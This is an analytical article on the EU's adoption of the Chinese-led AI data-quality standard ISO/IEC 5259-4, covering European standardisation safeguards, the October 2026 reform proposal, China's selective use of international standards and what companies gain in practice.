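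The Chinese rules also contain political requirements, such as respect for "core socialist values". The freely available text of the standard doesn't mention these, but the standard would be compatible with them because it defines good data as data that meet the organisation's own requirements. One company could use the process to remove politically forbidden passages from a dataset as easily as duplicates, and another could use it to search for discrimination against women.

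This neutrality helps explain why countries with very different laws could agree on the text. The definition comes from Part 1 of the series, which Chinese experts probably did not lead, so the neutrality is not a sign of Chinese influence. A European or American editor would very likely have kept the definition.

### Europe's safeguards

Europe has reason to care who writes international standards because it adopts so many of them. International standards make up a larger share of CENELEC's publications than of CEN's. Gornet and Maxwell found that 73% of CENELEC's publications came from IEC. When the Commission requests standards, existing ISO and IEC texts take precedence unless they cannot meet the request. Gornet and Maxwell therefore conclude that the membership of the international bodies matters to Europe, because those bodies' standards are likely to become harmonised standards.

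For AI, the Commission has used that exception and requested European standards instead. The most important safeguard is that EN ISO/IEC 5259-4 gives no presumption of conformity, which limits the damage a bad or biased text could do even after CEN adopted it.

Gornet and Maxwell explain that even an unrequested standard may become established on the market and so affect what experts regard as the state of the art. If thousands of companies organised their data work around ISO/IEC 5259-4, inspectors might come to expect its vocabulary and the records it calls for.

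#### Who may decide

A further safeguard is a law to improve the governance and integrity of European standardisation, which the Parliament and the Council agreed on in October 2022, as reported in EUbusiness' *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system* (2022). When the Commission requests a standard, the law allows only national standards bodies to decide whether to accept the request, which projects to start and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw a standard.

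The rule mainly changed ETSI, where companies can be members and vote, including the European subsidiaries of Chinese and other foreign companies. CEN and CENELEC already left such votes to national bodies. The rule did not formally apply to ISO/IEC 5259-4, because the Commission had not requested that standard, but the national bodies decided on its adoption anyway.

The 2022 rule governs voting, not drafting. Experts take part in drafting through a national standards body, and according to Gornet and Maxwell, anyone may apply to join one and pay the membership fee. The European branch of a Chinese company can therefore help write a European standard, as can an American company or a European trade union. Excluding foreign companies would deprive the committees of useful knowledge, so it makes more sense to tell the public who takes part.

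In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published three days after the Chinese press conference, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to secure more transparency from the organisations that write harmonised AI standards. Publishing who employs the experts involved would help outsiders spot Chinese influence as well as the corporate influence that prompted the original complaint.

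### The reform proposed in October 2026

The European Commission wants to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation. Its aims for the reform included more EU influence in international standardisation, faster work and better access for small companies (European Commission, 2025). It published its proposal on 6 October 2026. The Parliament and the Council still have to examine it, so none of the changes below applied when Fan Kefeng announced Europe's adoption of the standard.

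The proposal sets clearer deadlines for requested standards. It also clarifies when the Commission can use common specifications as a back-up, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. For comparison, ISO/IEC 5259-4 took four years and three months. If European committees worked that fast, they would less often have to choose between an unsuitable international text and none.

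The proposal also provides for stronger EU coordination in international standardisation. This could have a considerable effect in SC 42, where China has one vote and each participating EU country has its own. With a common position, the EU countries would have many times as many votes as China. Coordination would help less with drafting, because countries still need experts with the time and money to edit a text for several years.

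The Commission also wants to allow more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, subject to conditions and safeguards. This could make Europe more dependent on texts written elsewhere. Whether it helps Chinese-led work, American industry groups or open-source communities depends on how strict the conditions are. According to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking that harmonised standards comply with EU law and fundamental rights. It also wants a permanent team inside the Commission to replace the outside consultants who now assess standards.

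The European Commission proposes free public access to standards developed under EU law, following rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. ISO and IEC sell their standards, and Europe often bases its own on them. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists access to harmonised standards, and its effect on the use of international standards in EU regulation, among the problems behind the reform. If CEN turned an ISO text into a harmonised standard, the public might get it free, and ISO would lose sales. ISO and IEC could then become less willing to let Europe use their texts as harmonised standards. That would reduce the influence of China and every other country that works through ISO and IEC.

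### Does China use the international standards itself?

There is no sign that China has adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4 as a national standard. SESEC's December 2025 overview of China's national AI committee does not mention a Chinese edition, and neither do the reports of the November announcements. A Chinese edition may be in preparation or may have gone unnoticed, but officials celebrating the European adoption had good reason to mention a Chinese one.

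If China has not adopted the standard, Chinese companies can still follow the ISO/IEC text. But the same text would be a national standard in Estonia and Serbia and not in China, which led the drafting.

China borrows from other international AI standards without adopting them in full. Its 2025 national standard on assessing AI risk management, GB/T 46347, draws on ISO/IEC 23894 to describe the process, but adds its own model, which grades risks and specifies what an organisation must be able to do about them. SESEC describes the Chinese standard as "neither an adoption nor a modification" of the international text.

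The clearest example is ISO/IEC TS 25568, the Chinese-led project on the risks of generative AI. In December 2025, SESEC observed a meeting where Chinese experts discussed a national standard on the same subject, which Alibaba Cloud's experts were drafting. The drafters planned to borrow the international framework, but one of them said the international text's technical specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China. They expected to change the text so much that the national standard would not even count as a modified adoption.

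Many of the other Chinese experts supported the plan. Some wanted to publish the national standard before the international one, to give China's generative AI industry an early regulatory framework and a first-mover advantage. Despite leading the international work, they were evidently not convinced that its result would suit China.

Europe does the same. It adopted the international standard on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, unchanged, but is also writing its own for the AI Act. Both China and Europe use international standards for structure and vocabulary but write their own rules where their laws have specific requirements, so the alignment between them is shallow.

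China's engagement with international standards could become shallower. At the December meeting, Yang Lei described China's move from an "open-loop" AI ecosystem, which depended on foreign theories and technology, to a "closed-loop" one in which chips, models, testing and evaluation would all be Chinese. A country that develops its own tests has less need to accept foreign ones, although its exporters still need to accept them.

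Chinese and European standards committees are still in contact about data. In March 2026, the leaders of China's data committee met online with JTC 25, the European committee on data management and cloud computing. They agreed to meet twice a year, aiming to work together in the international committee on cloud computing. This supports the Chinese statement that regular channels exist. But the meeting involved neither JTC 21 nor China's AI committee, and exchanging information does not commit either side to the other's standards.

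### What companies gain in practice

A company in Guangzhou that already follows ISO/IEC 5259-4, for example, could keep the same procedures and records when selling fracture-detection software to European hospitals. A European customer could look up the process in a national edition of the standard, which would save the company some time explaining how it works. The standard's Chinese origin gives the company no further benefit, except perhaps easier access to people who helped write it.

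Most of this benefit existed before Europe adopted the standard, because the company could already follow the international edition. CEN's approval makes copies cheaper for the company's customers and discourages national standards bodies from publishing rival processes. These changes are useful, but they don't give the company access to a new market.

The adoption does little to reduce certification costs, because it does not change who has to assess the software. Any saving would come from the company having its records in order. The lower costs promised in the CCTV text carried by 每经网 depended on translated Chinese national standards, and even those can only help a European assessor understand a Chinese method.

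Data will probably be the exporter's larger expense, since the company may have to buy scans from European hospitals to supplement those from Guangzhou. A competitor in Munich probably already has more scans from European patients.

A European developer benefits most from the standard when it buys data or labels from abroad. Suppose a company in Munich hires contractors in China and in Canada, which has also adopted the text, to label fractures. Its contracts can refer both contractors to the same labelling process and use the same names for each party's duties. But the standard doesn't define a fracture or set a limit for errors, so the company still has to specify both itself.

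A European developer selling in China cannot assume that customers or regulators there will accept ISO/IEC 5259-4, even though Chinese experts led its development. The developer should first look at Chinese national standards. In December 2025, for example, China published three voluntary standards on large models to support its rules on generative AI and synthetic media. They cover general requirements, testing and service maturity.

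Reading Chinese standards has become easier. Since March 2026, China has offered free foreign-language versions of 2,613 national standards, in 11 languages including English. A small European company may therefore get a Chinese standard free but have to pay for the Chinese-led international one. Influencing Chinese standards is harder. According to SESEC, Siemens was the only foreign company that helped develop the first two of the three standards on large models.
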